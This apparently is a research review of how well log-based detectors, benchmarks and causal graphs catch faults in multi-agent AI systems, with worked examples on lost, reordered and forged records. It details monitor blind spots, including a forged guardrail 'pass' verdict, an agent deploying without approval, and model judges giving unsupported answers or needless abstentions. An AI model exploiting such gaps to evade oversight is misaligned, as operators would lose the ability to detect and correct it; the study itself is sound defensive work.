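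*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds automata from agents' logs, without examples of forbidden behavior. The automata record which step directly followed which. The paper uses them to predict the next step, to predict failures and to stop runs early. It reports that they take milliseconds to build and beat an existing method on all eight datasets, but that comparison was about helping agents reuse earlier workflows, not about detecting incidents. Such an automaton is sensitive to lost records. If one past log is missing the approval, the deployment appears to directly follow the patch, and the automaton will accept this sequence from then on unless the software filters out rare transitions.

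Other researchers start from written rules. *MANTRA* (2026) turns a document of rules into yes-or-no checks for each test scenario, and an agent passes if its tool calls satisfy all of them. The paper argues that the final state alone can't show whether an agent followed the right procedure, and that language models are inconsistent judges. *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to agents and writes its rules in temporal logic, the family of logics that Basin's monitor also uses. In two of its examples, an agent gives the same answer to a question but searches for files and reads them first in only one, so only the tool calls distinguish the two.

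In a benchmark, the software that runs the agent can also record every tool call, so such checks can reasonably treat a missing call as one that didn't happen. In a live system, the collector may lose records. If it lost the careful agent's search and reading records, that agent's log would look exactly like the careless one's, and a yes-or-no check would wrongly report a violation. Since the rules are already in temporal logic, they should also work with three truth values, which would let the check report "unknown" for the careful agent. The check could still report a definite violation for the careless agent, but only if that agent numbered its records.

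## Experiments with detectors trained on normal logs

An operator can't write rules for faults that nobody anticipated, but can train a detector on logs of normal runs and have it flag whatever departs from them. However, a damaged log also departs from normal, so every lost, repeated or misplaced record can cause a false alarm.

### Predicting the next record

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that predicts a log one record at a time. It reduces each record to its fixed text, so messages that differ only in a number count as the same type. A neural network uses the last *h* records to estimate how likely each type is to come next. The detector accepts the next record's type if it is among the *g* most likely and flags the record otherwise. It has to accept several types because a program connecting to another machine, for example, may log either that it is waiting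 or that it has connected. If the type is accepted, a second model checks the numbers in the record, including the time since the previous record.

Du and colleagues trained the detector on normal entries that made up less than 1% of a large log from HDFS, a distributed file system. They report almost 100% accuracy on the rest of the log. They assume that no attacker has altered the log.

Suppose such a detector trains on complete logs of approved deployments, in order of arrival: p1, c1, c2, r1, r2, c3, c4, c5. Let *h* be 3 and *g* be 1. Each row of the table changes one record of a normal run:

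| Defect | Log | First record flagged | Fault it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| r2 lost | p1, c1, c2, r1, c3, c4, c5 | c3 | C received an approval that R never sent |
| c3 arrives after c4 | p1, c1, c2, r1, r2, c4, c3, c5 | c4 | C deployed before it had approval |
| c4 repeated | p1, c1, c2, r1, r2, c3, c4, c4, c5 | second c4 | C deployed twice |

One defect can also spoil several predictions. When r2 is missing, the detector predicts r2 but receives c3. Its next two predictions are based on combinations of records that never occurred in training, so they could be anything.

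A larger *g* would prevent some of these false alarms, but it can hide real violations. Like an automaton built from logs, the detector can learn a false path from a few training runs that lost their approval records. With *g* = 2, it would accept the unapproved run however rare that path was in training, because it checks only the rank and c4 would be the second most likely record after r1.

A detector learns to treat defects that occur in every run as normal. If the operator sorts records by timestamp, R's slow clock puts r1 before c2 in all the training logs. The detector learns that order, so it may raise alarms on the first runs after someone corrects the clock.

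### Reconstruction error

Other detectors summarize a run as a list of numbers and use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the list into a few values and rebuilds it from them. After training on normal runs, it should rebuild similar runs well and unusual ones badly. A common measure of the difference is the mean squared error

error = (1/*n*) × Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

where *x*ᵢ is one of the *n* original numbers and *x̂*ᵢ is its rebuilt value. The detector raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold.

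Lost records can raise this error as much as a fault does. Suppose an agent's normal runs take 2 seconds per tool call, and the autoencoder compresses the number of calls and the total time into one value. It can rebuild "10 calls, 20 seconds" perfectly. If the collector loses half the call records, the input becomes "5 calls, 20 seconds". The closest normal run is "9 calls, 18 seconds", so the error is (4² + 2²)/2 = 10. A run in which a failing tool took 4 seconds for each of 5 calls would have the same error.

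### Tests on deliberately damaged logs

Detectors of the early 2010s mostly counted how often each type of record occurred in a sequence. Rewording a single message created a new type, and the operator had to retrain the model. In 2019, *Robust Log-Based Anomaly Detection on Unstable Log Data*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, measured how often record types changed in a large online service at Microsoft. Over eight versions, the number of types grew from 2,204 to 2,763, and changed types made up 30.3% of the total in the last version. When the researchers compared logs from two days about a month apart, more than 90% of the sequences were new, mostly because programmers had added one message. A widely used program for sorting messages into types also misclassified 18.6% of a sample of 7,401 messages.

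The detector LogRobust turns the words of each record into a vector, so that a reworded message gets a vector similar to the original's. A neural network then reads the sequence in both directions, gives more weight to the important records, and classifies the sequence as normal or anomalous. Unlike DeepLog, LogRobust learns from labeled examples of both normal and anomalous sequences, so someone must have identified past anomalies.

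For a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues altered public Hadoop logs, with changes that included removing, repeating and shuffling events. They scored the detector by F1, the harmonic mean of precision *P* (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of anomalies it catches):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

LogRobust's F1 was 0.96 with 5% injected changes and 0.89 with 20%. On the Microsoft logs, which had real changes and noise, its F1 was 0.84, 30% higher than that of traditional methods, according to the paper.

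To an operator, a fall in F1 from 0.96 to 0.89 could mean more false alarms, more missed anomalies, or both. An F1 of 0.89 could come from a detector that catches every anomaly but raises about 25 false alarms for every 100 anomalies, or from one that raises no false alarms but misses about a fifth of the anomalies. The two scores also don't show whether lost records did more harm than repeated or shuffled ones.

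LogRobust tolerates reworded messages, which would be useful for agent logs because two agents in one system may use different names for the same field. Comparing word meanings helps less with lost records, since they leave no words to compare.

Six years later, Hadadi, Xu and colleagues wrote in *LLM meets ML* that most log-based detectors still assume stable logs and that detection on unstable logs is under-investigated. Their detector, FlexLog, combines a language model with conventional machine learning so that it needs less labeled data.

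### Comparing faulty with fault-free runs

A healthy system can also produce different logs for the same work, because messages arrive in a different order and background tasks start at arbitrary times. In *Enhancing Failure Propagation Analysis in Cloud Computing Systems*, Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2019) tried to separate this harmless variation from the effects of faults in OpenStack, a widely used system for managing clouds. They ran the same workloads repeatedly without faults, then ran 2,137 tests with one injected fault each, such as an exception, a wrong value or a long delay. The system visibly failed in 1,432 of those tests.

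Their method reduces each record to a symbol that names the sender and the service it called. It then looks for the fault-free run most similar to the faulty one, based on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of symbols that appears in both runs in the same order. For runs of length *m* and *n*, the similarity is

similarity = |LCS| / √(*mn*)

If a normal deployment is logged as c2, r1, r2, c3, c4, c5 and the run under investigation is logged as c2, r1, c4, c5, the longest common subsequence has four symbols and the similarity is 4/√24, or about 0.82. The second log is missing r2 and c3.

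The method then uses a probabilistic model to select which differences to report. The model estimates from the other fault-free runs how likely each event is given the events before it, using as much of the preceding sequence as the data allow. With the thresholds Cotroneo and colleagues suggest, the method reports an absent event if its probability was above 80%, and an extra event if its probability was below 20%. For example, it reports that r2 is absent if R sends an approval in every normal run, but ignores the absence of a status message that P sends in only half of them.

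The paper calls these events "missing" and "spurious", meaning that the system really omitted or added the steps. Like an alignment, the method can't distinguish an omitted step from a lost record.

On fault-free runs, comparing sequences without the model wrongly flagged over 6% of events in two workloads and over 4% in the third. With the model, the rate was about 1% in all three. In exchange, the method overlooked slightly more failures:

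| Workload | Failures missed, comparison only | Failures missed, with the model |
|---|---|---|
| New deployment | 6.35% | 7.00% |
| Network management | 0% | 0.91% |
| Storage management | 0.88% | 1.37% |

A normal run of the largest workload has 243 events on average, so a 1% rate still means two or three false flags per run. That is acceptable for the paper's purpose, which is to help engineers trace the effects of faults they have injected. If the detector were used to find out whether a fault exists, it would probably raise an alarm in most normal runs.

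### LumiMAS

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, built detectors specifically for multi-agent systems. One autoencoder uses measurements of each agent's work, such as its duration and the number of tool calls and tokens (the units of text a model processes). Another uses vectors representing the text of the model's outputs. A third combines the compressed values from the first two.

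The experiments covered seven applications on two agent platforms, with more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. Each application's test set had 200 runs, half of them with failures. The main results are for agents that used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The table compares the combined detector with LogBERT, an existing detector that relies on the sequence of events. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs that a detector flagged.

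| Failure | Combined F1 | Combined false-alarm rate | LogBERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.733 | 11.6% | 0.320 |
| Biased answers | 0.661 | 32.6% | 0.640 |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 0.803 | 23.8% | 0.665 |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 0.941 | 6.0% | 0.960 |
| False information planted in a database | 0.536 | 65.4% | 0.765 |

LogBERT did well on the web-page attack, which made agents follow one deceptive link after another, changing the sequence of events. It did much worse on hallucinations, where the sequence can look normal even though the text is wrong. This suggests that an agent detector needs the text of messages, which OpenTelemetry makes optional. But adding inputs doesn't always help. On the planted information, the text-only detector had an F1 of 0.714, while the combined detector had an accuracy of 47.7%, slightly worse than a coin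 toss.

Averaged over all the failures tested, the combined detector had an F1 of 0.754, a recall of 76.8% and a false-alarm rate of 26.7%. At a realistic failure rate, such as 10 in 1,000 runs, it would catch about eight failures and raise about 264 false alarms, so only 3% of its alarms would be real. Solomon and colleagues also have a language model review the alarms, which cuts the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average but would still leave more than 100 false alarms in this example.

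The combined detector took 0.057 seconds per decision, compared with more than 8 seconds on average for the fastest language-model judge. This covers only the calculation, so waiting for late records would add to the delay. The autoencoders train on normal runs, but Solomon and colleagues set the alarm threshold to maximize F1 on a validation set that was half failures. An operator without examples of failures would have to set the threshold another way.

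The main experiments don't include damaged logs. Lost records would change the counts of tool calls and tokens, as in the example of 5 calls in 20 seconds. Solomon and colleagues found that replacing a tool can require retraining, so the detector reacts to changes to a system that aren't failures.

### Matching runs with past failures

In *EAGER* (March 2026), Zhang, Hong and colleagues describe a detector that flags a step when it resembles a stored failure, rather than when it differs from normal logs. They argue that a multi-agent system built for one purpose handles similar tasks with the same agents, so its failures tend to recur. In one of the three systems they examined, all the failures came from incorrect code, a badly divided task or running out of rounds.

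EAGER compares runs by turning each agent's reasoning, and then the whole run, into vectors. It trains the model that produces the vectors on several wordings of the same question, assuming that similar questions usually lead to similar reasoning. This training doesn't need labeled failures, but the store of past failures does. EAGER checks each agent's reasoning as soon as the agent finishes, and the whole run at the end.

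Detection F1 was 73.6% on AutoGen-Code, 86.2% on RCLAgent and 80.0% on SWE-Agent. Detection took between 4.6 and 5.2 seconds, longer than the 2.5-second tool call in the deployment example, so C would have to wait for the check before calling the tool. The paper describes its evaluation as preliminary and reports neither a false-alarm rate nor a test with damaged logs.

Lost records should affect EAGER differently from a detector that looks for departures from normal. If the collector loses the reasoning that contains the error, EAGER has nothing to match against its stored failures and will probably miss the failure. It would also miss new kinds of failure, which detectors trained on normal logs are supposed to catch.

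### LLMRCA

Tan, He and colleagues, in *LLMRCA* (2025), address a later step. Their system receives a request that is already known to be faulty and ranks the possible causes, so the paper doesn't measure how often it would raise a false alarm on a normal request. It builds a graph from traces, log messages, hardware measurements and details such as the prompt, then uses an autoencoder that takes the graph's connections into account. Some parts of the graph are harder to rebuild than others, so the system standardizes each part's error:

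*Z* = (error − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that part's error on normal requests. The parts with the highest *Z* are the main suspects, and a further check discards those not connected to the request by a chain of abnormal parts.

The test application answers questions using retrieved documents and is not a multi-agent system. Tan and colleagues injected 42 faults, from a shortage of processor time to an outdated database. For faults that affected performance, LLMRCA ranked the right component first in 73.3% of cases when all requests asked the same question, and in 65.9% when they asked 100 different ones. The best of the eight existing methods reached 42.9% and 33.3%. For faults that affected the quality of answers, LLMRCA ranked the right cause first in over 91% of cases. Once trained, it analyzed 300 requests in about 1.8 seconds.

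Tan and colleagues removed incomplete records from the training data and filled gaps in hardware measurements with the average of the neighboring values, which can erase a short spike that falls in a gap. Their closest test of lost records left out one kind of data at a time. For the 100 different questions, the share of correct first choices fell from 65.9% to 40.9% without hardware measurements, to 50.9% without details of the request, and to 63.2% without log messages. These differences partly reflect the choice of faults, since many of the injected faults were resource shortages. They also show only the effect of removing a whole kind of data from the system's inputs, not the effect of scattered gaps.

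### Normal variation in agents

Conventional software mostly takes the same path when it gets the same input, so a missing usual step is good evidence of a fault or a lost record. Agents can validly take different paths. C might run the tests itself one time and leave them to R the next. If a log has no record of C testing, C may have left the tests to R or skipped them by mistake, or the collector may have lost the record.

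Variation among normal runs limits what a detector can detect. Under the 80% threshold of Cotroneo and colleagues, the detector does not report a missing step if agents take that step in only 70% of normal runs. Lowering the threshold to 60% makes the detector report the missing step, but it then also flags the 30% of normal runs in which agents validly skipped it. For a mandatory step, such as an approval, a written rule avoids this tradeoff.

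Even recognizing two runs as similar is difficult. EAGER describes a test in which RCLAgent ran five times on each of nine questions, and people confirmed that the five runs for each question were similar. When two general-purpose text-comparison models searched for the similar runs, their top ten results included only 13.3% and 22.2% of them. If each search covered the other 44 runs, ten picked at random would include about 23% on average. The models therefore seem to have done no better than chance, which is poor enough to raise questions about the test as well as the models.

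A detector can allow for variation that has a measurable cause. Tan and colleagues found that response time depended almost entirely on how much text the model generated, with a correlation of 0.962, so a 4-second response can be normal for a long answer but a sign of trouble for a short one. LLMRCA therefore predicts a normal response time from the number of tokens and groups requests by that prediction. Without this grouping, the share of correct first choices for the 100 different questions fell from 65.9% to 59.1%. If the record containing the token count is lost, a normal long answer could look abnormally slow.

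### Random damage and real losses

Experimenters usually damage logs at random, whereas real losses come in clusters. If an experimenter deletes 5% of records independently, a 64-span run has a 96% chance of losing at least one, but it loses only about three on average. If a collector instead refuses 5% of requests and each request contains one whole run, the average loss is the same, but 95% of runs arrive intact and the rest disappear. A detector that scores each run it receives raises no alarm for the missing runs, so its F1 under random deletion is of little use for predicting how many incidents it will miss when whole runs are lost.

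Random deletion also removes records from healthy and failing runs alike, whereas a real crash can cause a failure and destroy the records of it. The missing records can help the detector, because a log that ends early is unusual, and Du and colleagues list early endings among the signs of an attack. But a network outage can cut off a healthy run's log at the same point.

Shuffling a stored log tests whether a detector can cope with out-of-order records but not with delayed ones, because all the records are available when the test begins. In the approved run, the detector would have to decide at 9.5, more than five seconds before the approval record arrives.

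Finally, experimenters know what happened in each run, so they can mark an answer as correct even when the damaged log doesn't support it. If they delete both approval records from the approved run, its log matches the unapproved run's, but the correct answer is still "normal" for the first and "anomalous" for the second. Ordinary F1 gives no credit for abstaining, so tuning a detector to maximize it doesn't favor reporting that a log is inconclusive.

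## Experiments that inject faults and withhold telemetry

After a detector flags a run, the operator still has to find out what went wrong and where. To measure how well a log supports that, researchers can cause a known fault and test whether a detector can identify it. They can then repeat the test with part of the telemetry (the monitoring data a system sends out) hidden. Most detectors in these experiments are general-purpose language models that read a trace and answer questions about it.

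### Ten faults in five applications

*When Agentic Executions Fail* presents AgentChaosBench, a benchmark from the University of Toronto. Its five applications write database queries, books, social media posts and web pages, and evaluate job candidates. Each has three to five agents that exchange messages over A2A and call tools over MCP. Software between an agent and whatever it calls can delay a response, raise an error, change a result, repeat a call, send a task to the wrong agent or overrule a guardrail.

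The researchers ran each application on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, which gave 250 faulty traces and 25 clean ones. They compared every faulty trace with the clean run of the same input to check that the fault had left a sign in the trace, and removed any field that directly identified the fault.

The median trace has about 108,000 tokens and the longest about 638,000, too many for most of the models tested. The models therefore read a shortened version with one line per span, giving the span's name, status, duration, output size, number of identical calls and a short preview. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the only model that could read every full trace, was slightly less accurate on the full traces than on the shortened ones and cost 8.6 times as much to run.

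Four Qwen models run on the researchers' own machines ranked the right fault first in 13.6% to 19.2% of the faulty traces. DeepSeek-v4-pro reached 24.8%, and a random guess would be right 9% of the time. No model named both the fault and the faulty component in more than 22% of cases. The table shows how many of the 25 traces for each fault had the right fault among a model's top three guesses.

| Fault | Sign in the trace | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
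|---|---|---|---|
| Tool fails | Error status | 25 | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | Timeout error | 20 | 23 |
| Another agent responds slowly | Delay, mixed with that agent's own work | 13 | 7 |
| Tool responds slowly | Delay of 15 seconds | 9 | 11 |
| Agent repeats a call | At least three identical calls | 6 | 2 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | Different tool from the clean run | 5 | 3 |
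| Task goes to the wrong agent | Different recipient from the clean run | 3 | 10 |
| Response is too large | Output over 1.3 times the clean run's | 1 | 0 |
| Tool result is corrupted | Different output from the clean run | 5 | 4 |
| Guardrail is bypassed | A "pass" verdict | 1 | 1 |

Three random guesses out of the eleven possible answers would include the right one 27% of the time. The models did far better than chance on the two faults that write an error into the trace. On the other eight, DeepSeek-v4-pro succeeded in 38 of 200 traces (19%) and Qwen3-14B in 43 (21.5%), so both did worse than guessing.

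The models often failed to use evidence they had, as the results for repeated calls show. The shortened trace includes a count of identical calls, which is at least three in all 25 traces with this fault. A simple rule could have caught every case, but DeepSeek-v4-pro listed the fault in only two. The paper leaves rule-based detectors to future work, so its low scores reflect how these models performed without special training. A better detector might get much more from the same traces.

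Such a rule would raise false alarms. In one trace, the agents' software polled an event queue 1,591 times in the same way, although the injected fault was an oversized response rather than a loop. Duplicate records of a single call could also look like a loop.

Qwen3-14B classified 24 of the 25 clean runs as normal, and DeepSeek-v4-pro classified 22 as normal. One false alarm in 25 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 20%. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-v4-pro again, its first diagnosis was different in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy hardly changed.

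### Clean runs and forged verdicts

Several of these faults are hard to recognize without knowing what is normal, so the researchers gave three of the Qwen models the clean run of the same input alongside the faulty one. The share of faults that the models included in their top three guesses rose by 3.9 percentage points for the smallest model and by 10.7 for Qwen3-14B. For Qwen3-14B, the share rose by 55 points for oversized responses and 35 for slow tools. For corrupted results, it fell by 5 to 15 points across the three models, because a wrong but plausible result doesn't look corrupted even next to the right one.

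An operator would probably gain less. The benchmark's clean run uses the same input and model, with random variation in the model's output turned off. An operator usually has only earlier runs of similar requests, in which agents may have taken different but valid paths.

The bypassed-guardrail fault replaces the guardrail's verdict with a pass, and a detector that reads only the verdict can't tell this forged pass from a real one. According to the paper, the clean run didn't help because the guardrail also passes a harmless input there.

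That explanation fits poorly with the paper's definition of the fault as a request that gets through when the guardrail should have blocked it. If the guardrail should have blocked the request, the clean run should contain a block, and comparing the clean and faulty runs would reveal the fault. If the request was harmless, the forged verdict matches the real one and nothing forbidden happened. The result is better evidence about forged verdicts than about harmful requests that get through.

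A forged pass is the closest thing in the benchmark to a spurious record, because the trace contains a decision that the guardrail didn't make. To detect it, an operator needs evidence other than the verdict. A detector could judge the request again using its text and the written policy. The guardrail could also sign its verdicts so that other software couldn't alter them unnoticed.

### Removing one group of fields at a time

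*TelemetrySuffBench* uses constructed traces in which the fault and its visible effect lie several steps apart. In each run, a group of agents and tools has to update one item, such as a support ticket. In a faulty run, one component chooses a reference to the wrong ticket, and this choice is the origin step. The reference is valid, so nothing fails at that point. Later, the software looks up the reference and updates the wrong ticket, and a final check finds the mismatch.

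The benchmark has 96 clean traces and 216 faulty ones, which form 108 pairs. Both traces in a pair have the same task, wrong reference and outcome, but the fault enters at a different component in each.

With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the origin step in 97.2% of the faulty runs. GPT-5.5 found it in 90.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 84.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max in 33.8%. The researchers then reduced the traces. One version kept only the fields with direct equivalents in OpenTelemetry's conventions. With that version and two similar ones, every model's F1 for detecting a failure was at least 99.5%, but no model found the origin step in more than 0.5% of cases. Nearly all the answers named a symptom, the update of the wrong ticket, as the origin.

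Detection was easy here because the final check had already reported the failure. Faulty traces also outnumbered clean ones, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of about 82%. When the researchers kept only each event's type, status and links, the weakest model scored 82.7%, barely above that baseline.

To find out which information matters for the origin step, the researchers divided the fields into seven groups and removed one group at a time from 144 of the faulty traces. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the five models for six of the groups.

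| Fields removed | Accuracy in finding the origin step |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3–100% |
| Decision content (the chosen reference) | 0% |
| Provenance (what each reference points to) | 9.0–66.0% |
| Links between events | 56.2–100% |
| Tool inputs, results and state changes | 81.2–100% |
| Values compared in the final check | 39.6–99.3% |
| Error status | 41.0–100% |

The seventh group, identity, contains the names and types of agents and events. With only identity, decision content, provenance and the values from the final check, the models found the origin step in 86.1% to 100% of cases. When the researchers also removed identity, the range fell to between 5.6% and 61.8%.

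Some of the extra detail made performance worse. Qwen 3.7 Max improved from 40.3% to at least 81.2% without tool inputs, results and state changes. The paper suggests that details of later events can draw a model away from the origin. Wang and colleagues' survey makes the related point that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

The zero for decision content partly reflects how the researchers built the benchmark. Once the chosen reference is hidden, the two traces in a pair are identical, so no method could average more than 50%. The models scored zero rather than near 50% because 98.1% of their answers named the step that looked up the reference. In a real log, other records might contain clues to the origin.

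A smaller test used a different fault, in which a component accepts evidence that it should have checked against other evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol found the fault's origin in 92% of the 25 faulty runs with the full trace and in none without the decision content. Removing that content made the faulty traces identical in groups of five, so no method could average more than 20% without it.

For the unapproved deployment, the decision content would include the text of P's message to C. If P forgot the rule and the log omits that text, a model would still detect the incident but would probably identify C's deployment call as the origin.

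*trajectory-judge* (2026) compares language-model judges that read only an agent's final reply with judges that read every step. Reading the steps made no measurable difference when an injected fault changed the reply, but the judges needed them to detect faults that left the reply unchanged.

### Full and partial traces of real failures

Failures that nobody injected are harder to trace. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems that answered research questions or repaired software. For each failure, experts labeled the responsible component and the decisive step. The traces include everything each agent received before it acted, such as its instructions and the messages visible to it.

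The researchers then hid this input, the metadata, or both. The metadata describe the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design. These are the results for a language-model agent that could search through the trace:

| Visible information | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No input | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

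The paper reports that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%, which *TelemetrySuffBench* quotes as 76.5%. This is a relative gain. With full traces, the agent correctly identified the decisive step in 30% of the 220 failures, up from 17%, or about 29 more correct answers.

The input matters because an agent's output often doesn't show what information the agent received. C could write "deploying the patch" whether or not its prompt contained P's rule. A record of the model's input would show whether the rule was there, even if C's software had cut P's message from the prompt.

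Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When, an earlier benchmark whose logs contain only the agents' outputs. They judged that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of its 184 failures from those logs. If a detector correctly abstained on those failures, a benchmark that expects one answer for each failure would count the abstentions as errors.

*TelemetrySuffBench* also tested its five models on 218 of the TraceElephant traces. The models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases with the fuller version of the traces and in none with the content removed. The best of these models had reached 97.2% on generated faults. The tests cut each agent's input to 3,000 characters, which may explain part of the gap, but real failures also have messier causes.

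The two benchmarks also differ in which step must be identified. TraceElephant's decisive step is the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it, the experts blame the verifier. Under the definition used here, the origin step is the one where the first agent invented the fact. The experts often disagreed about the decisive step before they discussed it. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.72 for the responsible component.

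An operator would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The detector that scored 30% had the correct answer to the agents' task, and accuracy fell to 26.1% without that answer. Letting the detector rerun parts of the system raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, but an operator can't safely repeat every action. TraceElephant contains only failed runs, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

### When two origins fit the same log

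If a log fits two possible origins of a fault, a detector should report the ambiguity instead of choosing one. *TelemetrySuffBench* tests this with 72 of its pairs of traces. In each pair, the faults entered at different components, but the researchers hid fields until the model received identical input for both traces, including the instructions and the list of possible answers.

Suppose a model names the retrieval component as the origin. That answer is right for one trace and wrong for the other, and nothing in the log favors either trace, so a correct answer is luck. The operator who had to judge the deployment at 9.5 from names and times was in the same position. The researchers count every answer that names a single origin as unsupported, even when it is right.

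According to *TelemetrySuffBench*, earlier benchmarks found that language models often answer questions they should decline. One of them, AbstentionBench, tested 20 models on questions with unknown answers, false premises or too little information, and found persistent failures.

When the researchers hid most of the fields, no model gave a valid answer that named a single origin. When they left as many fields as possible without making the traces distinguishable, the models differed greatly. The table compares a plain prompt, which states the rule for abstaining, with a stricter one that also tells the model to try to rule out other origins before it answers. An abstention is needless if the trace had enough information to identify the origin.

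| Model | Unsupported answers, plain | Unsupported answers, stricter | Needless abstentions, plain | Needless abstentions, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The stricter prompt cut the rate of unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three models and didn't help the other two. On a new set of traces from the same generator, it helped four of the five, so the result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro may depend on the sample. The stricter prompt had the largest drawback for GPT-5.6 Sol, which then declined to answer about a third of the questions that it could have answered.

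A detailed log that lacks the decisive field seems more likely to mislead these models than a nearly empty one, so operators should be cautious about relying on a prompt alone. An ordinary program could first check whether the log contains the fields a diagnosis needs, and query the model only if they are all present.

The benchmark accepts only answers that name one origin or none. When there are two possible origins, the most useful answer would name both, because the operator could then look for evidence to tell them apart.

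### Deleted, repeated and reordered records

*TelemetrySuffBench* and TraceElephant hide fields but keep every step in the trace. In *TelemetrySuffBench*'s tests of the seven groups, a marker replaces each hidden field and the event's number stays visible, so the model can tell that the event happened and that information is missing. A lost record leaves no marker, and if it recorded the origin step, the right answer may not be on the list.

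Hiding a field can also be much more damaging than losing records at random, because it affects every run. Suppose a diagnosis needs two records, one of the chosen reference and one listing what each reference points to. If the collector loses each record independently with 5% probability, about 10% of runs lose at least one of the two. If the operator never logs the chosen reference, every run lacks it. The accuracy figures for hidden fields therefore can't be used to predict the effect of a given loss rate.

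Delaying a tool is also different from delaying its record. When AgentChaosBench slows a tool by 15 seconds, the span correctly shows a longer call. If only the record is delayed, the span shows the normal duration but reaches the collector late. Until the record arrives, an operator can't tell which delay occurred. The benchmark's detectors don't have this problem because they read only finished traces.

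Some researchers remove records for other purposes. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hides an identification number in an agent's choices so that someone can later prove where the agent came from. At each step, the agent lists its possible next actions and their probabilities. The software then uses a secret key to choose an action in a way that follows those probabilities and encodes part of the number.

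Each encoded bit gives one equation about the number. Recovering an eight-bit number takes eight independent equations, and with *r* surviving bits, where *r* is at least 8, the chance of having them is at least

1 − 2^−(*r* − 8)

If a run contains 20 bits and half of them are lost, the remaining ten are enough to recover the number at least 75% of the time. Huang and colleagues tested their code by deleting steps independently at random from logs of tool-using agents. The average run in that setting contained only 4.9 bits, so they used 25 longer runs and also tried combining several runs. Their code withstood deletions much better than simply repeating the number did.

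This works because the software spreads the number across the run, so one surviving step can replace another. An approval isn't spread out like this. In the example, only r2 and c3 record it, and other surviving records can't replace them. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) applies a related idea by building traces of authorship into the agents' text, so an auditor can work out which agent wrote what without the log.

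In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) try to link attacks on separate agents to the same attacker. They tested their method on attacks with reworded prompts, irregular timing or shuffled tool calls. These changes alter what the agents receive and do, whereas lost or delayed records alter only the log. The method's similarity score weights the sequence of tool calls at 60%, the wording of prompts at 40% and timing at zero. Timestamp errors should therefore matter only if they change the order of calls. If every tool event were lost, the method could still compare the wording of prompts, whereas a detector that needs one particular approval record has no other evidence to use if that record is lost.

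*CatchBench* (2026) comes closer to reproducing the effect of a crash, because it tests failure detectors on only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a run. Using all its features, one detector ranked a failed run above a successful one about 81% of the time after the first quarter and 82% after the whole run. The later records added little, perhaps because the detector mostly recognized the kinds of runs that tend to fail. Such a detector could work without the end of the log, but it might not show what went wrong there.

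Other tests add or rearrange records and treat the change as a fault. *BabelJudge* (2026) inserts invented tool calls or repeated steps into an agent's trajectory and tests whether a language-model judge prefers the original. For ordinary web services, *Chain-Aware Encoding for Microservice Trace Anomaly Detection* (2026) counts deleted, swapped and duplicated spans as anomalies to detect. A detector that does well on such tests might raise an alarm whenever the collector damages the log of a healthy run.

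Methods for finding the origin step often assume that records are in order. *CoLFA* (2026) regroups the interleaved steps of several agents so that related work appears together, but it starts from a trace in chronological order. *DoVer* (2025) explicitly leaves out logs from agents that run asynchronously, which are the most likely to have ordering problems.

No published experiment appears to have dropped, repeated or reordered the records of a multi-agent system and then measured how well a detector finds faults. AgentChaosBench would be a convenient starting point, because its traces have known faults and matching clean runs. Researchers could damage the faulty traces and the clean runs in the same way, for example by deleting all of one agent's records or holding some records back until after the detector has to answer.

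## Tests of causal graphs built from agent logs

When researchers hid the decisive information in a log, language models usually identified the step where the damage became visible as the cause. A causal graph can help avoid this mistake. Its nodes are events, and an edge from one event to another means that the first influenced the second. Software starts at the visible failure and follows the edges backwards to earlier steps that may have caused it. The result depends on the accuracy of the edges, some of which the software copies from the log and some of which it guesses.

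### Building a graph and searching it

Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describes a simple version of the procedure. (An unrelated logging framework has the same name.) The software works through these steps:

1. It creates a node for every action in the log, such as a tool call, a message or a decision.
2. It draws an edge between consecutive actions of the same agent.
3. It draws an edge from the sending of each message to its receipt.
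4. It draws an edge from each action that produces data to each action that uses the data, which it finds by tracking references to variables.
5. It starts at the failure and collects the events with edges into it, then the events with edges into those, up to a set number of rounds.
6. It ranks the collected events by how likely each is to be the origin.

On a complete log of the unapproved run, steps 2 and 3 give the edges p1 → c1, c1 → c2, c2 → r1, c2 → c4 and c4 → c5. A backward search from the deployment, c4, finds c2, then c1, then p1. It does not reach r1, because no path leads from R's receipt of the patch to the deployment. These edges are the direct steps of the happens-before relation, so the search finds every event that could have influenced the deployment. The data edges in step 4 are stronger evidence of influence, because they show that one action used another's output.

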